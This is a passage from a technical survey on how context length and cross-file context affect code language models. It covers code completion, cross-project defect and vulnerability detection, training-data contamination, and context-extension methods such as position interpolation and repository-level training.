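In the last column, which comes closest to a programmer's normal work, a model can use every file in the project except the one it is predicting. An LSTM would have needed separate training for each test file, which Hellendoorn and Devanbu judged impractical. Their larger LSTM took about three days to train, compared with about 15 seconds for the n-gram models. There was also no way to remove a file's influence from an LSTM after the programmer had moved on from it.

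The LSTMs were also limited by a fixed vocabulary of about 74,000 tokens, with a generic "unknown" token standing in for every other name. The scores in the table give credit for predicting "unknown", which is useless to a programmer. Without that credit, the updated LSTM scored 3.93 bits on the first million test tokens and the nested cache scored 1.92. The LSTM averaged 17.63 bits on names outside its vocabulary, compared with 0.72 for the nested cache. On all other tokens, the LSTM was better by about 0.23 bits. A mixture of the two models scored 1.25 bits overall.

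*Big Code != Big Vocabulary* (2020) also treats the result of the 2017 experiment as a vocabulary problem, citing it as evidence that neural models struggled to scale beyond about a hundred projects because every new project brings new names. Later models avoid this by splitting unfamiliar names into shorter tokens. The 2017 experiment is therefore good evidence that LSTMs could neither update quickly nor produce new names, but weak evidence that they couldn't use project context.

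### Transformers with 512 tokens

Much of a file often fell outside the context window of the small transformers that followed. In *LongCoder*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) calculated that the average Python file on GitHub is 2,090 tokens long and that 24% of files exceed 2,048 tokens. They gave conventional transformers such as CodeGPT and UniXcoder 512 tokens of context, or 25 to 50 lines.

In a longer file, a model limited to 512 tokens gets only those just before the cursor. It loses the imports at the top first, then the earliest class and function definitions. In the billing file, this would often remove the import that shows where `convert` comes from. A widely used set of Python completion tests largely hid the problem because half of its examples had fewer than 200 tokens of context.

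One of their examples shows the effect of truncation on Codex, a much larger model from OpenAI. A file imports a function called `timestamp_now` near the top and needs it much later. Codex chose the right function with a context limit of 2,048 tokens and the wrong one with a limit of 512.

LongCoder itself accepts 4,096 tokens. To avoid the cost of comparing every pair, it restricts attention to three groups of tokens:

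- **The sliding window.** Each token attends to the 512 tokens before it. Information can travel further by moving one window back in each layer, but it weakens with every step, and crossing 4,096 tokens takes eight of them.
- **Bridge tokens.** The model inserts up to 16 extra tokens at regular intervals. Each one summarises the stretch of code before it, and all later tokens can attend to it, so any earlier text is at most two steps away.
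- **Memory tokens.** A parser finds the imports and the definitions of classes and functions. The line breaks that end up to 64 of these statements remain available to all later tokens.

The model therefore keeps at most 592 positions in memory at a time, compared with 4,096 for full attention.

LongCoder's gains were modest. On files with at least 512 tokens of context, it reproduced the original line exactly in 17.9% of Python cases, 26.4% of Java cases and 31.3% of C# cases, compared with 16.6%, 23.9% and 28.0% for UniXcoder, the best of the 512-token models. One likely reason is that the test lines were a random sample, and most lines of code depend mainly on the text just above them.

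An ablation, which removes part of a system to measure that part's contribution, gives clearer evidence. When Guo and colleagues restricted a trained LongCoder to the last 512 tokens, its score fell from 17.6% to 16.7% in Python and from 31.2% to 28.8% in C#, close to UniXcoder's level. The weights were unchanged, so the distant text must account for most of LongCoder's gain over UniXcoder.

Which distant text the model kept also mattered. Removing the memory tokens lowered performance by about one percentage point in each language, and placing them at regular intervals instead of at imports and definitions lowered it by half a point to a point.

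### Adding text from other files

A context window large enough for the whole file still leaves out the rest of the project. Three sets of tests published in 2023 measured how much this omission matters by giving models the current file alone, then the same file with extracts from other files.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *CrossCodeEval*, a set of about 10,000 tasks from 1,002 repositories in Python, Java, TypeScript and C#. To find lines that depend on another file, they replaced everything a file imported from its own project with empty classes, then ran a program that reports undefined names. Any name this left undefined had to be defined in another file. They kept only the first use of each name, because a model could copy later uses from the first.

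They also discarded tasks that a small model, StarCoderBase-1B, could complete from the current file alone. This removed less than 10% of the tasks, but it is part of the reason models score low when given only the current file.

In one example, CodeGen, an open code model with two billion parameters, had to write a test for a class called `CaseConverter`, which was defined in another file. It called a method named `convert_camel_to_snake`, which was a reasonable guess from the name of the test but doesn't exist. When the prompt included the class definition, the model correctly wrote `camel_to_snake`. Ding and colleagues conclude that the model failed because of missing context rather than limited capacity.

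*RepoBench* (Liu, Xu and McAuley, 2023) used 1,669 Python and Java repositories from 2023, to reduce the risk that models had trained on them. It compared lines that use something from another file for the first time, lines that use it again, and lines that use nothing from other files. In the main comparison of search methods, Codex had a budget of 6,400 tokens in every condition. Without text from other files, it could use the whole budget for the current file, so a longer prompt can't explain the gains from adding that text.

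Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *RepoCoder*, proposed searching twice. The system first looks for passages that share many tokens with the unfinished code, adds them to the prompt and generates a draft. It then searches again with the draft as part of the query. Even an incorrect draft can resemble the relevant code more closely than the lines above the cursor do. Their evaluation includes completing whole functions, which they checked by running the project's own tests.

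The table shows results with a single search. Scores are the percentage of exact matches, except for whole functions, where they are the percentage that passed the tests.

| Source | Model | Task | Current file only | With text from other files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Python lines | 40.6 | 55.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Calls to the project's own functions | 34.1 | 47.7 |
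| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Whole functions | 23.3 | 38.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | Codex | First uses, Python | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Codex | First uses, Java | 30.7 | 32.7 |
| Ding and colleagues | StarCoder | Python | 8.8 | 15.7 |
| Ding and colleagues | StarCoder | C# | 4.5 | 13.6 |

A second search raised the score for whole functions to 42.6%, matching the score from a search whose query included the correct answer.

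In the tests by Ding and colleagues, the average Python prompt was 939 tokens long, and StarCoder had a window of about 8,000. The missing definition would have fitted easily, so the size of the window doesn't explain the low scores when the prompt contained only the current file.

Text missing from a model's input could matter as much as the choice of model. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of CodeGen with 350 million parameters and a limit of 2,048 tokens. With two searches, it completed 33.9% of calls to the project's own functions, about the same as the much stronger GPT-3.5 Turbo did when given only the current file.

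However, the added text sometimes helped without supplying a missing definition, perhaps because extracts from the same project show a model how its programmers usually write. For first uses in Python, Liu and colleagues found that random extracts from the same project raised Codex's score from 26.8% to 28.1%, about a quarter of the gain from the best search. They ran the random condition only once, so this result is only an indication. Text found by search also improved scores by about two points on lines that used nothing from other files.

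Zhang and colleagues also report that the most useful passages usually contained similar statements or other calls to the same function, and they expect little benefit in repositories with little repeated code. For the billing line, a search for similar code would probably return other calls to `convert` that also leave out the rounding rule. Those calls would help a model complete the line in the usual way, but wouldn't show that the default had changed.

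Search by similarity sometimes did little better than random choice. Liu and colleagues tested whether models could pick the right passage from at least ten candidates. CodeBERT, an early transformer for code, did so for 6.6% of first uses in Python, compared with 6.4% for random choice. UniXcoder did so for 17.7%. These searches used only the last three lines before the cursor.

### Missing text and unused text

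If a model improves when researchers add text to its prompt, the original prompt lacked useful information. The improvement also shows that the architecture could use at least some of that information, since the weights didn't change. The 2023 tests are therefore strong evidence that people supplied code to these models poorly, and much weaker evidence of a flaw in the models themselves.

Some failures remained even when the relevant text was in the context window. In tests by Ding and colleagues, adding retrieved text led StarCoder to correctly complete 376 Python lines it had previously got wrong, but it also got 192 of its 235 previously correct answers wrong. The window had ample room, so the new text wasn't displacing the old. Even when the search query included the correct answer, StarCoder's exact-match score in Python was only 21.0%. Not all of the remaining 79% are failures to use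 the text, because exact matching rejects correct code with different wording and the search could still miss the right passage.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) came closer to separating the two causes in *DevEval*. They collected 2,690 functions from 119 Python projects, wrote a description of each, and asked models to write the code. They scored the answers by running tests, so different wording didn't count as an error. About 74% of the functions depended on other code in the project.

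Without any project code, GPT-4 Turbo passed the tests for 21.6% of the functions and GPT-3.5 Turbo for 18.0%. On HumanEval, a set of self-contained programming tasks, they scored about 88% and 73%. GPT-4 Turbo's lead was therefore only 3.6 points without the project code, compared with about 15 on tasks that included everything the models needed.

Adding the code above the function in the same file raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 18.0% to 38.9%. Adding other files from the same folder raised it to 43.0%. Replacing those files with the exact definitions that the original function used raised it to 44.8%. Most of the benefit came from the same file, which averaged about 2,500 tokens. That is too long for a 512-token model but fits easily in GPT-3.5 Turbo's 16,385-token window.

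More than half the functions still failed when the prompt included every definition that the original code relied on. In one case the model called a nonexistent function, `create_connection`, although the prompt included `connect`, the function it needed. Li and colleagues blame the length of the prompts and the mixture of fragments from different files. Their experiment doesn't isolate either cause, and some failures were probably ordinary programming mistakes, since GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed about a quarter of the self-contained tasks.

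Whole projects were too long to test. They averaged 1.15 million tokens, about nine times GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000-token window, which was among the largest then available. The longest had 9.3 million tokens. Even a million-token window is slightly too small for the average project in this set.

Besides gaining longer windows, later models may also have improved by training on whole repositories. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a family of models trained on whole repositories as well as separate files. At every size tested, these models beat the previous generation on a newer version of the RepoBench tests, with prompts of up to 16,000 tokens. The two generations may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that repository training caused the gain.

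*DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) compared models under the same context limits. On the tasks from Ding and colleagues, every model could use up to 2,048 tokens, including at most 512 from other files, and received the same search results. DeepSeek-Coder still beat other open models of about seven billion parameters in all four languages. Some of the earlier models' errors must therefore have come from using the available context less well, or from weaker programming ability, rather than from the context limit.

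## Tests on projects the model was not trained on

A model can do well on projects from its training data and much worse on new ones. To measure the difference, researchers use a project split, which sets aside whole projects before training and uses them only for testing. They compare the result with a random split, which divides every project's files or functions at random between the training and test sets. The random split estimates how well a tool would work for a company that trained it on the company's own code, while the project split estimates how well it would work for a new customer.

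A model may score lower on new projects for several reasons. New projects use different names and coding habits. A random test set often contains near copies of training code, which raise the model's score on that set and make the drop on new projects look larger. A function may also depend on code elsewhere that the model never receives. A larger context window directly addresses only this last cause, so its benefit depends on how much of the drop comes from missing code.

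Most of these studies report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of a model's warnings that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of real faults that it finds. F1 equals 2PR/(P + R), so it is low if either one is low.

### Defect prediction before deep learning

Defect prediction estimates which parts of a program probably contain faults, so that testers can start there. In *Cross-project defect prediction* (2009), Zimmermann and four colleagues used data on 12 systems, including Firefox, Internet Explorer and the programming environment Eclipse. They trained a model on one set of data and tested it on another, in 622 combinations. A combination counted as a success if precision, recall and accuracy were all above 0.75. Only 21 combinations (3.4%) succeeded.

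Accuracy also depended on which project was used for training and which for testing. A model trained on Firefox predicted faults in Internet Explorer with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.88. A model trained on Internet Explorer predicted faults in Firefox with a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.04, so it missed almost every faulty part.

The 3.4% figure exaggerates the contrast with familiar projects because the threshold for success was high. Of the six kinds of predictor Zimmermann lists from earlier work within single projects, only two had both precision and recall above 0.75.

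The models' inputs were measurements such as the share of lines that had recently changed, the complexity per line and the number of earlier bugs per line. The inputs included no source text, so unfamiliar names and a short context window can't explain the failures. More likely, the same measurement meant different things in different projects. Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski later replicated 24 methods published between 2008 and 2015 in *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches*. The best one standardised the data, which puts measurements from different projects on a common scale.

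### Copied code

In *code2vec*, Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018) trained a network on 14 million methods (functions that belong to a class) to predict a method's name from its body. The network turns each body into a fixed-length list of numbers (an embedding). It could suggest names for methods in files outside its training set, though that is a mild test. According to *A Survey on Machine Learning Techniques for Source Code Analysis* (2021), Kang and others studied whether the embeddings were useful in other contexts, which tests transfer to new tasks rather than new projects. In *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, Allamanis (2018) checked whether copied files had inflated the scores on method naming and several other tasks.

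He treated two files as near duplicates if they had most of their names and constants in common. In ten widely used datasets, between 4.7% and 68.7% of the files or functions were duplicates. If d is the share of surplus copies in a test set, then:

measured score = (1 − d) × score on unique files + d × score on surplus copies

Suppose a model scores 50% on unique files and 90% on copies. If a fifth of the test set consists of surplus copies, the measured score is 58%.

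Allamanis then scored trained models on test sets with and without files that also had near duplicates in the training set.

| Task and model | With copies of training files | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Next token in JavaScript, small neural model (accuracy) | 55.1% | 49.1% |
| Names only, same model (accuracy) | 17.7% | 8.6% |
| Method names in Java, code2vec (F1) | 51.0% | 44.7% |
| Variable names in JavaScript, JSNice (accuracy) | 55.0% | 34.4% |

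Predictions of names worsened most, because a rare name is easy to predict when the training set includes the file that contains it. Larger versions of the small neural model gained more from the copies, so duplication can also distort comparisons between models.

Splitting the data by project removes many copies of training files from the test set, but not all, since programmers also copy files between projects. In the Java collection used for code2vec, 24.1% of test files had a near duplicate in the training set after a random split, compared with 8.9% after a project split. Some copies belong in a fair test because they also occur in real use. For example, a tool that restores readable names to scrambled code will often process well-known libraries.

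### Detectors of security flaws

The largest performance drops in this literature are in detectors of security flaws. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) tested four published detectors on real code, including functions from the Chromium browser and the Debian operating system. One of them, VulDeePecker, is an LSTM originally trained on a dataset with many artificial examples. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared BigVul, a popular dataset, with its own cleaner dataset, PrimeVul. The models included the seven-billion-parameter StarCoder2.

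| Detector | Original test | F1 | New test | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | Partly artificial code | 85.4% | Chromium and Debian, no retraining | 12.2% |
| VulDeePecker | Partly artificial code | 85.4% | Chromium and Debian, retrained | 15.7% |
| StarCoder2 | BigVul | 68.3% | PrimeVul, trained on BigVul | 3.1% |
| StarCoder2 | BigVul | 68.3% | PrimeVul, trained on PrimeVul | 18.1% |

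Across all the detectors that Chakraborty and colleagues tested, F1 fell by an average of 73% without retraining and 54% with it. Unfamiliar projects can't explain the 54% drop, because they split the new data at random for retraining. VulDeePecker had therefore trained on both Chromium and Debian, and it still scored only 15.7%. Its original data had been much easier, partly because the examples were simpler. VulDeePecker's preprocessing also cuts code into short pieces and replaces names with generic labels, which left 67% of the pieces in the original data as duplicates.

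PrimeVul doesn't split its data by project either. Ding and colleagues trained on the oldest 80% of the code changes and tested on the newest 10%, so a project could appear in both. PrimeVul also has far more accurate labels than BigVul, where only about 25% of the functions labeled vulnerable really were. Its test set contains no exact copies of training functions, while 12.7% of the functions labeled vulnerable in BigVul's test set were such copies. Vulnerable functions are also rarer in PrimeVul, at about 2.7% of the test set, which lowers F1 because the same false alarm rate produces more false alarms for every real flaw.

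These results are good evidence that the published scores were far too high, but much weaker evidence of how well a detector works on projects it was not trained on.

### Changing only the split

*JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) tested models on several splits of the same collection of about 30,600 Java methods from more than 700 projects. UniXcoder's F1 fell from 0.446 on a random split to 0.298 on new projects. GraphCodeBERT, another small transformer for code, fell from 0.343 to 0.256. CodeBERT fell from 0.422 to zero because it classified every method in the new projects as safe.

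In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*, Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues (2026) studied the related task of recognising which commits (saved sets of code changes) fix a security flaw. They used 88,687 commits from 1,341 C and C++ projects and kept related projects, such as a project and its offshoots, on the same side of the split between training and test data. With this split, CodeBERT's F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.53 when the models received only the code changes. A simple model that used only word frequencies fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. Duplicates probably explain little of this, because Loose and colleagues had already removed duplicate commits. Much of what the models learned was evidently project-specific vocabulary.

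Renaming identifiers can test how much a model relies on familiar names. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) describes a vulnerability detector trained on the video software FFmpeg and tested on QEMU, which emulates computers. Its PR-AUC, a summary of precision across all levels of recall, was 0.436, compared with 0.642 for a random split. Renaming the identifiers lowered the random-split score to 0.549 but raised the cross-project score to 0.458. The gap shrank by more than half, mainly because the detector lost an advantage on familiar code. But a variant based on code metrics instead of tokens lost nearly as much from renaming, so the procedure may have removed more than names.

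Unfamiliar names may also explain a large drop in exact matches for models that write repairs. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) compares random and project splits of BigVul. On new projects, exact matches with the programmer's own repair fell by 88 to 90%, but CodeBLEU, which gives credit for partial similarity, fell by only 21 to 30%. The paper concludes that the models had not learned repairs that transfer. It's also possible that many of the repairs had roughly the right form but the wrong names, since an exact match is almost impossible without knowing the names used in the new project.

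### What a single function leaves out

In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) asked whether one function contains enough information to decide if it is vulnerable. Of 81 papers on machine-learning detectors in leading venues from 2020 to 2024, 88% had set up the task as judging each function on its own. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours on 300 functions labeled "vulnerable", 100 from each of three popular datasets. They judged that 151 really were the source of a flaw, and that deciding this required information from outside the function in all 151 cases.

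One function, from the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite, divides by a number called `num_splits`. The program crashes if another function passes in zero, but the function is harmless if every caller rules out zero first. For 82 of 90 functions labelled as secure, the researchers could also invent surrounding code that would make them vulnerable.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a lower but still large share in *Graph Is the Verifier*. They had Claude Opus 4.8 assess 138 vulnerable functions, and it judged that 99 (72%) required outside evidence. In most of those cases, the evidence was in a function that the vulnerable one called.

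Missing context helps explain why detectors rely on clues that don't transfer to new projects. When the input lacks the facts that decide the answer, a detector can still score well by learning which words tend to accompany a "vulnerable" label, but it has little else to use when the words change. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, ignoring the order and structure of the code. It scored an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul, where the best published detector scored 0.96. On DiverseVul, it scored 0.11, compared with 0.48 for the best detector, so word counts don't work this well on every dataset. Missing context doesn't by itself explain why scores fall on new projects, because a random split leaves out the same context.

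### Larger models and repository code

If missing context were the main problem, code from the rest of the repository should help most on new projects. Loose and colleagues tested this with RepoSPD, which extends UniXcoder with information about calls and dependencies in other files. On PatchDB, a collection of C and C++ commits, they compared it with plain UniXcoder and Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open model with 80 billion parameters. The last two columns show the share of security fixes each system missed when false alarms were limited to 0.5% of other commits.

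| System | Input | F1, random split | F1, new projects | Missed, random split | Missed, new projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | Code change | 0.58 | 0.53 | 94% | 95% |
| UniXcoder | Code change | 0.65 | 0.62 | 84% | 88% |
| RepoSPD | Change and repository context | 0.67 | 0.62 | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Code change | 0.69 | 0.67 | 86% | 95% |

The largest model had the best F1 and the smallest drop, but under the strict limit on false alarms it missed as many fixes in new projects as the word-frequency model did. Repository context raised UniXcoder's F1 by two points on the random split but not at all on new projects. It helped more on another set of new projects, which included only fixes for flaws listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. There it raised F1 from 0.59 to 0.66, but Qwen3-Coder-Next reached 0.68 without repository context.

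Loose and colleagues also retrained Qwen3-Coder-Next with at most 512 tokens per code change instead of 16,384, and its scores barely changed. This is only weak evidence against using longer inputs, because nearly two-thirds of the changes fitted into 512 tokens. A manual check of 50 fixes that the model had missed is more informative. In 54% of them, the change itself contained no decisive evidence, so the model needed facts from elsewhere. The disappointing results with added context therefore suggest that systems supplied the wrong code or failed to use the right code.

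An agent can choose what to look up. Li and colleagues tested this on projects outside the training set, using pairs of functions before and after a repair. A model succeeded on a pair only if it classified both versions correctly, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Given only the function, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 27.3% of pairs and GPT-5.5 on 15.2%. JitVul, an existing agent that could follow calls through the repository, succeeded on 5.1%. Their own agent, VulAgentRL, uses a much smaller model with seven billion parameters and searches a graph of the whole project's code. It was trained with rewards for citing the right evidence as well as for reaching the right verdict. It succeeded on 37.8% of pairs, and on 30.2% in a further test with functions from 217 other repositories.

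Access to the repository was therefore not enough, and the training made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had no access to the repository in this test, so their results don't show what they could have done with access. Neither study covers newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. For the models tested, the gap between familiar and new projects had narrowed by some measures but had not closed.

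### Test projects in the training data

General-purpose models can attempt these tasks without further training. On the new projects in the Java collection, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 both had an F1 of about 0.42 on a sample of 200 methods, well above UniXcoder's 0.298 on the full test set. These projects were new to UniXcoder and the other models that Szolnoki and Antal had fine-tuned on the rest of the collection, but the large commercial models may have already trained on them.

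When Loose and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 a code change and no web access, it repeatedly responded with the correct CVE number or the identifier of the exact commit, which suggests that it had seen this information in training. A model may have trained on the project's code, on the commit that fixed the flaw, or on a public notice describing it. Training on the project's code gives the model an advantage similar to that of a random split, but training on the notice is worse because the notice contains the answer.

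One remedy is to test only on flaws published after a model's training data ends. Szolnoki and Antal found that 59% of their date-based test set was older than Claude Sonnet 4's cutoff. In a sample of 200, the model's F1 was 0.480 on the newer cases and 0.444 on all of them, so memory doesn't seem to have raised its score, although the newer cases may have been easier. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) describes a similar check of GPT-4 on flaws from 2024 and 2025. Its AUC at identifying the vulnerable lines was about 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, so it still had some ability on recent code, but not much.

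Few recent flaws are available for testing. Loose and colleagues wanted to check GLM-4.7, a model with 355 billion parameters, but their CVE-based set contained only 18 fixes from after its training cutoff. Changing the dates also changes the mix of projects. When the researchers moved the training and test periods forward together, CodeBERT's F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.29, which they attribute mostly to different projects and fewer recorded fixes in the later data. A low score on recent flaws therefore doesn't prove that earlier scores depended on memorization.

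Researchers can also inspect what a model writes while it works. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) reports no sign in the sessions that models explicitly relied on published descriptions or patches, but it doesn't rule out contamination. A model could use what it remembers without mentioning it. Code that has never been public, such as the company's billing repository, would make a cleaner test.

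### What a larger window can repair

In the billing repository, a larger window could supply the converter's definition and history, which a single function leaves out. It could also help with unfamiliar names, because a language model can pick up vocabulary from the project files in its window. The cache models of 2017 improved a great deal in a similar way once they could use the rest of a project.

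Giving a detector more text does not correct what it has learned about flaws in general. If omitting an optional setting was nearly always harmless in its training projects, it may fail to flag `convert(price, "EUR")`, which omits one, even when its input includes the old and new defaults. The code also does not show how common flaws are in a new project, and that rate affects how readily a detector should raise a warning.

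Better training data can help with such differences. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) reports that detectors trained on several existing datasets did much worse on an independent benchmark than on their own test data. UniXcoder trained on TitanVul, a new dataset, did better on the independent benchmark (0.767 accuracy) than on its own test data (0.584). The two tests may differ in difficulty, but the change was in the training data, with no increase in input length.

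## Experiments that lengthen the context window

Engineers can learn more about the context window by modifying one model than by comparing two, because models with different windows usually differ in many other ways too. They can change the model's position encoding, training text or attention calculation, then test whether it can use distant text. Few published experiments change only one of these, but together the experiments help separate the possible causes of the earlier limit on usable context.

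Context windows grew from several hundred tokens in BERT, an early transformer, to thousands in GPT-3, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. *OctoLong* (Paul, Helm and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the windows of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have doubled every five months on average. At that rate, a window would grow from 512 tokens to a million in about four and a half years.

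### Fitting long texts into familiar positions

Position interpolation shrinks the position numbers of a long text so that the rotary angles stay within the range that occurred in training. If L is the old length and L′ the new one, a token at position m is treated as if it stood at:

m · L / L′

Suppose a model trained on 4,000 tokens has to handle 32,000. The method divides every position by eight, so token 32,000 gets position 4,000. Without this division, a pair of numbers that rotates 0.0001 radians per position would rotate 183 degrees over the full window. With it, the pair rotates 23 degrees, the same as over 4,000 tokens in training.

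Neighbouring tokens are now only an eighth of a position apart, which makes it harder for the model to tell which came first. A faster pair that used to turn 5.7 degrees from one token to the next now turns 0.7 degrees. The model therefore needs further training, but according to *YaRN* (2023), a few billion tokens were enough, several orders of magnitude fewer than in the original training.

*The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024) describes the main experiment, which extended LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters from 2,048 tokens to as many as 32,768. The control models, trained on long text with ordinary position numbers, adapted slowly and predicted long texts less well than the models with interpolated positions, which needed only a few hundred training steps. Unfamiliar position signals were therefore a large part of the problem. The original paper,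 *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023), reports that the extended models kept most of their ability on short texts.

Later methods try to preserve short distances better. As *PoSE* (2023) explains, the rotation speeds come from a formula with a base of 10,000, where j numbers the pairs from zero and d is the length of the query:

θⱼ = 10000^(−2j/d)

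Raising the base leaves the fastest pair at one radian per token and slows each successive pair more. With a base of 10 million, the slowest pair turns about a thousand times more slowly than before. YaRN combines a change of base with ordinary interpolation, in proportions that vary by pair. The slow pairs get most of the stretching, because the fast pairs reach no new angles at long distances.

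### A test on long code without retraining

In *An Evaluation of Context Length Extrapolation in Long Code* (2026), Ghosh and Gupta tested whether such changes help models with code without retraining. They used ReRoPE, a method related to position interpolation and YaRN. ReRoPE keeps normal positions for the nearest 512 tokens and compresses greater distances. They had four general-purpose models complete the next line in files from the LongCoder test data.

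The table gives their edit similarity in Python, where 100 is a perfect match. StreamingLLM keeps only the first few tokens and the most recent ones. PagedAttention and FlashAttention change how a computer stores or calculates attention, but not the mathematical result.

| Model | Training length, tokens | Ordinary rotary | ReRoPE | StreamingLLM | PagedAttention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
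| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 2,048 | 8.9 | 19.3 | 12.7 | 2.3 | 11.0 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | 2,048 | 23.9 | 24.6 | 18.9 | 22.8 | 23.9 |
| Sheared-LLaMA, 1.3 billion | 4,096 | 17.3 | 18.1 | 17.6 | 15.1 | 17.3 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 4,096 | 12.2 | 22.8 | 18.5 | 19.9 | 12.2 |

ReRoPE performed best for all four models in Python, but PagedAttention and FlashAttention did better for Vicuna in C# and Java. Exact matches stayed below 1% in every condition, compared with 17.9% for LongCoder in Python. The rate may be so low because the models always generated 100 tokens, even though the task was to complete one line.

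These results are weak evidence about long context. The files averaged only about 3,100 tokens, so most fitted within Llama 2's training length, yet Llama 2 had the largest gain in Python. PagedAttention should score almost the same as the ordinary attention calculation, but it raised Llama 2's score by nearly eight points. If a software difference can change the score that much, ReRoPE's gain of about ten points is hard to interpret.

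### Training on whole repositories

A model also needs long texts to train on, and these are scarce. Stallone, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Granite Code Models to 128K Context*, made them by joining files from the same repository. They started with two of IBM's Granite models, which had 3 and 8 billion parameters and windows of about 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, and proceeded as follows:

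1. They linked each file to the files it imports, removed any loops, and sorted the files to follow these links.
2. They put documentation and build files first, then the linked files, then everything else in folder order.
3. They kept only 10% of documents shorter than 4,096 tokens. The remaining collection averaged 73,451 tokens per document.
4. They trained the models with windows of 8,000 tokens, then 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000, for 500 steps each. Along the way they raised the rotary base from 100,000 to 10 million.

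All this took about 4 billion tokens, or 0.1% of the original training. The next table shows how often the larger model completed a line exactly, on the LongCoder data and on RepoBench lines that use something from another file for the first time.

| Test | 8-billion-parameter model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCoder data | Before | 41.9% | 23.7% | 19.1% | 15.0% |
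| LongCoder data | After | 56.5% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 57.4% |
| RepoBench | Before | 27.9% | 23.0% | 15.7% | 7.8% |
| RepoBench | After | 42.7% | 44.0% | 44.8% | 44.5% |

The extended model beat the old model by 42 points at 32,000 tokens on the LongCoder data, mainly because the old model broke down on inputs beyond its window. In practice, a programmer would have shortened the input. The extended model did about as well with 4,000 tokens as with 32,000, so there is little sign that the extra text improved its predictions. It also beat the old model by nearly 15 points at 4,000 tokens, where the input fit in both models' windows. More training on related files is a more likely cause of that gain than the longer window.

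RepoQA is a better test of whether a model can use distant text. The model has to find a function in 16,000 tokens of code from a plain-English description, then reproduce it. When answers at least 80% similar to the original counted as correct, the larger model's score rose from 0.6% to 39.2%, so it could now use distant code, though not reliably. On short coding tasks, performance fell by only about one percentage point on average.

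Stallone and colleagues describe repository packing and the emphasis on long documents as critical. However, they changed the positions, the text and the length together, so these scores can't show how much each change contributed.

### Joining code across repositories

Joining the files of one repository still leaves out the libraries that its code calls. OctoLong adds them by following calls out of the repository. Paul and colleagues began with 92,000 good-quality files from 12,000 Python repositories and built a long document around each file:

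1. Install the repository and the libraries it depends on in an isolated environment.
2. Find every call to a function or class in the starting file. A language server, the kind of program behind the "go to definition" command in code editors, then locates each definition, even in another project.
3. Copy each definition and place it before the starting file.
4. Look up the calls inside the copied code in the same way, and put the new definitions in front. Stop after ten rounds or 128,000 tokens.
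5. Discard the document if it has fewer than five levels or if fewer than 60% of the lookups succeeded.

The result was about 58,000 documents averaging 107,000 tokens each. If the starting file were the billing code, the converter's definition would appear before it, and the functions that `convert` calls would appear before that definition. The document would include only the installed version of the converter, so it wouldn't show that the default had changed.

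To check whether long documents really contain long-range links, Paul and colleagues counted "key tokens" in the last 8,000 tokens of each document. Two language models predicted each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the nearest 2,000 to 10,000 tokens. A token is a key token if:

log P(token | all earlier text) − log P(token | nearby text) > 2

With natural logarithms, this means that the distant text makes the correct token more than 7.4 times as likely.

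| Training text | Median length, tokens | Key tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 88,329 | 0.87% |
| Academic papers | 16,565 | 1.34% |
| Documents joined through citations | 4,012 | 0.29% |
| Documents joined by similarity | 147,269 | 2.24% |
| Code from single repositories | 4,879 | 1.82% |
| OctoLong, up to ten rounds | 201,477 | 7.09% |

OctoLong's share of key tokens is 3 to 24 times as high as in the other collections. Length partly explains this, because a document of 5,000 tokens has no distant text to use. But books are long and still have few key tokens, so a long document doesn't necessarily train a model to use distant text. Even in OctoLong, about 93% of tokens gain little from distant text, so next-token prediction only occasionally trains a model to use it.

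### What the OctoLong ablations isolate

Paul and colleagues extended the context windows of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. They first trained the models on a mixture of about 50 billion tokens, 12% of it OctoLong documents, and then on about 10 billion tokens of instructions and examples of tool use. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture of the same size that contained no OctoLong documents and was modelled on an earlier collection called ProLong.

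| Test, 8-billion-parameter model | With OctoLong | ProLong mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing calls through a repository | 33.2 | 28.8 |
| Finding differences between two versions of a repository | 26.6 | 24.0 |
| Questions about a repository | 65.2 | 62.2 |
| Finding a function from its description | 64.8 | 61.6 |
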